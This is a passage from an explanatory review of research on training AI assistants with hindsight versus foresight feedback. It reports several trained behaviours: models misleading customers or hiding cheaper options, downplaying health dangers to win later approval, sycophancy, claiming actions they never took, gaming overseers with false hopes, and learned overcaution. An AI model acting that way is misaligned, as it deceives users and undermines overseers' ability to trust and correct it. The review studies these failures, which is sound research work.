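The simulator doesn't have to be a stronger model than the assistant. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes while also being trained as the assistant, online training still gave a positive utility of 0.12, with a rating of 0.49. A chatbot can mislead a customer about a television and still predict correctly, from the product table, what the customer will find on unpacking it.

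This depends on the simulator staying accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted the probability of a hazard to within 2.4 percentage points on average. Further training with a judge that truthfully compared pairs of outcome descriptions moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that could not occur in the situation described. A comparison shows which of two descriptions is more realistic, but not that one outcome happens 8% of the time and the other 92%. Training on what happened avoided nearly all of the damage. A company that builds a simulator for hindsight feedback should be wary of trying to improve it with the kind of comparisons it uses to train the assistant.

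Liang and colleagues also tried restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and checked whether training on one task affected others. They tested Llama-3-8B on standard benchmarks before and after such training:

| Benchmark | Before training | After immediate feedback | After hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting invented content in answers (higher is better) | 57% | 50% | 58% |
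| Avoiding invented content, average of four tests (higher is better) | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| Changing answers to suit the user's preferences (lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

Hindsight feedback did little more than prevent a drop in the score on the first benchmark, but it raised the score on the second. It changed sycophancy by less than two points in either direction, so these results give little reason to think that hindsight training in a shop setting substantially reduces sycophancy elsewhere.

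### What the simulated customers could not show

In the earlier dishwasher conversation, the chatbot left out a cheaper model that also met the customer's need. Even with partial hindsight, the customer never learned of that model, so nothing in the feedback discouraged the omission. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage an assistant to conceal or misstate prices. The rater sees more because the rating comes later, but the assistant can still gain from whatever remains hidden, which is the problem Lang and colleagues described.

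A language model gave all of the feedback used for training. To check it against people, Liang and colleagues had 30 people in each of ten scenarios deal with two shops and choose the one they preferred. The simulated customer agreed with the majority in all ten scenarios, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But with only ten scenarios, all would still match about 11% of the time if the true rate of agreement were 80%. The description of this check also doesn't mention people learning the outcome before they chose. The check is therefore better evidence that the model can simulate immediate preferences than that it can simulate hindsight ratings, and it doesn't show whether a simulated customer reacts to bad luck as a person would.

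The models that learned from this feedback were small even by the standards of 2023 and 2024, when Meta released them. The shop is also unusually simple, because each customer has one firm requirement and the answer is in a table. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as models become better at predicting consequences, but they haven't tested it on a leading assistant.

### Luck in the feedback

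The results of much advice depend partly on luck, unlike whether a television has 8K. A rater who judges by the result will therefore sometimes prefer the worse advice.

Suppose that better advice succeeds 80% of the time and worse advice 60%. The simulator runs each once, independently, and the rater prefers whichever succeeded. The better advice alone succeeds in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of comparisons, and the worse advice alone in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. In the other 56%, both succeed or both fail, so the result doesn't separate them. Of the comparisons in which exactly one succeeds, the worse advice wins

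0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32) ≈ 27%

A system that learned from one such comparison would get the order wrong more than a quarter of the time. But most comparisons favor the better advice, so errors become rare as the number of comparisons grows. After 11 comparisons with a clear winner, the worse advice wins a majority only about 5% of the time, and after 51, less than 0.1% of the time. Companies don't need to repeat the same comparison this often if the reward model can learn from many similar ones.

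*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) analyses this kind of noise mathematically for AI agents that learn by comparing several attempts at a task. If a faulty grader marks each true success as a failure with probability q, the average training step is (1 − q) times the step a perfect grader would give. With q = 0.1, the average step is 90% as long and points in the same direction. This holds for the simplest version of the method. A common variant, which also divides by the spread of scores in each group, can change the direction somewhat.

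A single step can still be badly wrong. Suppose an agent makes eight correct attempts and the grader wrongly fails one of them. The common variant then gives that attempt a score of −2.47 and the others +0.35 each, although all eight were correct.

Testing every attempt under the same chance events can reduce the noise. In the example above, the simulator could test both pieces of advice on the same day, with the same weather and delays. If every event that ruins the better advice also ruins the worse advice, the worse advice can never succeed when the better advice fails. This reduces the noise less if the two fail for different reasons.

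Sakib tried this with a small agent that used office software, giving all attempts at a task the same pattern of software faults. The final success rate was 5.1 percentage points higher on average than when each attempt had its own faults, but the experiment missed the learning target Sakib had set in advance. When the random errors were in the grading instead of the software, sharing them across attempts made almost no difference to learning.

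### When raters fear some outcomes too much

Simple outcome bias does not necessarily spoil the training signal either. Suppose raters add half a point after any success and subtract half a point after any failure. This is unfair to sound advice that was unlucky, but over many ratings, advice that succeeds 80% of the time gains an average of 0.3 points, while advice that succeeds 60% of the time gains 0.1. The bias therefore increases the better advice's lead by 0.2 points.

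An assistant trained on ratings given after the outcome can learn to give worse recommendations if raters give some outcomes too much weight. Suppose a treatment gives 95% of patients a benefit worth 10 points and does the other 5% harm worth −60 points, while waiting gives everyone 4 points. The treatment is the better recommendation, with an average value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 6.5. Now suppose the harm is so vivid that raters count it double. They would value the treatment at 9.5 − 6 = 3.5, which is less than the value of waiting, so the assistant would learn to be overcautious. Collecting more ratings would measure the 3.5 more precisely but would not correct the bias.

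This is a bias only if the extra weight is a mistake. If patients who think about it calmly consider the harm that bad, the figure of −60 was wrong and the raters are right.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly concludes that training amplifies sycophancy even when the reward model has unlimited data, because the raters' preferences favor it. The paper proposes reducing the reward for agreement, which requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Correcting for excessive fear of harm would likewise require an independent estimate of how much the harm should count.

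Research doesn't establish that bad outcomes generally sway people more than good ones. Parents in the experiment by Damnjanović and colleagues reacted about equally to both. But users could still favour cautious advice because they seldom learn how the bolder option would have turned out. Even when Baron and Hershey told students how a rejected gamble would have turned out, this changed their ratings only half as much as the result of a gamble someone had taken. An assistant that recommends waiting may therefore lose few points for missed benefits. Simulation could help by showing raters what would have followed from each option.

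A language model acting as the rater may have its own biases. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how 11 models learn from chance results. In each of 256 invented office tasks, a model read about an earlier run that had used one of two tools and had succeeded or failed. It wrote a lesson, and a fresh copy of the model read the lesson and chose a tool for the next run. The copy could also see a log of hundreds of runs, which showed that one tool was clearly more reliable.

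After the better tool had failed by chance, models that read the resulting lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models that read an irrelevant note. Lessons from the worse tool's lucky successes had almost no such effect. Lessons from failures had much less effect when the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. Without that statement, a model could reasonably take a recent failure as a sign of a current fault, so not every switch was an error.

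Nakayashiki also told the models to judge whether the decision had been sound given only what was known beforehand, which lowered the 11.6% to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change lowered it to 3.1%. Six models showed a clear effect of chance failures, and five showed little or none. These models were writing notes rather than rating answers, but a company that uses models as hindsight raters could first run the same kind of test on them.

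### Waiting for real outcomes

Asking about real outcomes avoids a simulator's errors, but companies have to decide when to ask. Williams and colleagues included a task in which users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it had a pleasant experience at first and gave better feedback later in the conversation. The assistant learned to play down the dangers so that more users would go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it shows how feedback given after an outcome can still come too early to reflect the harm.

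The conversations with Claude suggested that many users never discover an error. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, measured how this can affect training. Small models handled simulated customer-service requests by day, and each night they trained on the conversations that seemed to satisfy the customer. Customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often thanked the model for changes it had not made, and about 80% of the conversations accepted for training were failures.

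After 30 days, the larger of the two models' score on a test of customer-service tasks had dropped from 23% to 4%. Versions trained only on true successes also dropped, to 13%. With three runs of each, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. Kongsilp suspects that the successful conversations covered too narrow a range of skills, since about three quarters of them concerned airline bookings.

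In a separate shopping experiment, customers did know whether they had received the right product, but some of them politely thanked the model after a failure. Kongsilp built a filter that accepted only clear approval of the result. Four of five models then did well for two weeks, but they had only about two conversations a day to learn from and had lost most of their gains by day 60. Kongsilp suggests learning from actions instead, such as returned goods and cancelled bookings. Politeness doesn't affect these actions, and they can reveal errors that customers missed at the time. But customers can also return a product because they changed their minds, so returns would be a noisy signal of bad advice.

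For personal advice, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that companies offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Companies would ask volunteers days or weeks later about regret or progress towards their goals, and train on the answers once they had validated them. A user who has consulted an assistant twenty times about a relationship may regret how things went, but it is hard to tell which reply was responsible. Anderson and colleagues suggest comparing whole series of conversations, which removes the need to identify that reply but requires a long wait for each result. A quicker option is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from the conversation so far. Training would then depend partly on foresight again, and the assistant could learn to produce conversations that the model scores highly but that don't lead to good outcomes.

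Anderson and colleagues also discuss critics' objections that follow-up surveys may be biased, sparse and intrusive, and that an assistant trained for well-being may impose its makers' idea of a good life. They reply that participation should be voluntary, that companies should collect as little data as possible, and that users should be able to overrule the assistant. But voluntary participation would not make the surveys representative, because people who answer weeks later may differ from those who don't.

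### The case for rewarding foresight

Some researchers want training to rely less on later outcomes. *MONA* (2025) proposes rewarding each action of an AI agent for its immediate result, plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. This is meant to keep the agent from learning a multi-step plan that scores well in a way the overseer would not understand or accept. The agent gains nothing from the later success of such a plan if the overseer doesn't approve each step in advance.

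This is nearly the opposite of RLHS, and the two methods have complementary strengths and weaknesses. An assistant rewarded for later satisfaction could learn to influence how users see the outcome, for example by persuading them that a failure was a success. An assistant rewarded for foresight approval could learn to give the overseer false hopes. *MONA* accepts the second risk because cheating within a single step should be easier to address than cheating spread over many steps.

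Overseers can also misjudge the agent's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers a choice between a safe path and a quicker one that only a skilful agent can take without disaster. If raters judge the quality of the decision and assume a perfect agent, they will prefer the quick path. An agent that learns this preference without acquiring the skill may have a catastrophic accident. The paper argues that raters should instead assume roughly the best agent training can produce.

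How well foresight works also depends on what the overseer can look up. An overseer with the product table could reject the false claim about 8K before anyone bought the television. That feedback would be immediate and unaffected by luck, like the ratings from the group in the train study that saw only the records. But an overseer can't look up whether a message to an estranged sister will mend the quarrel, so they can be as mistaken as the user when they approve it in advance.
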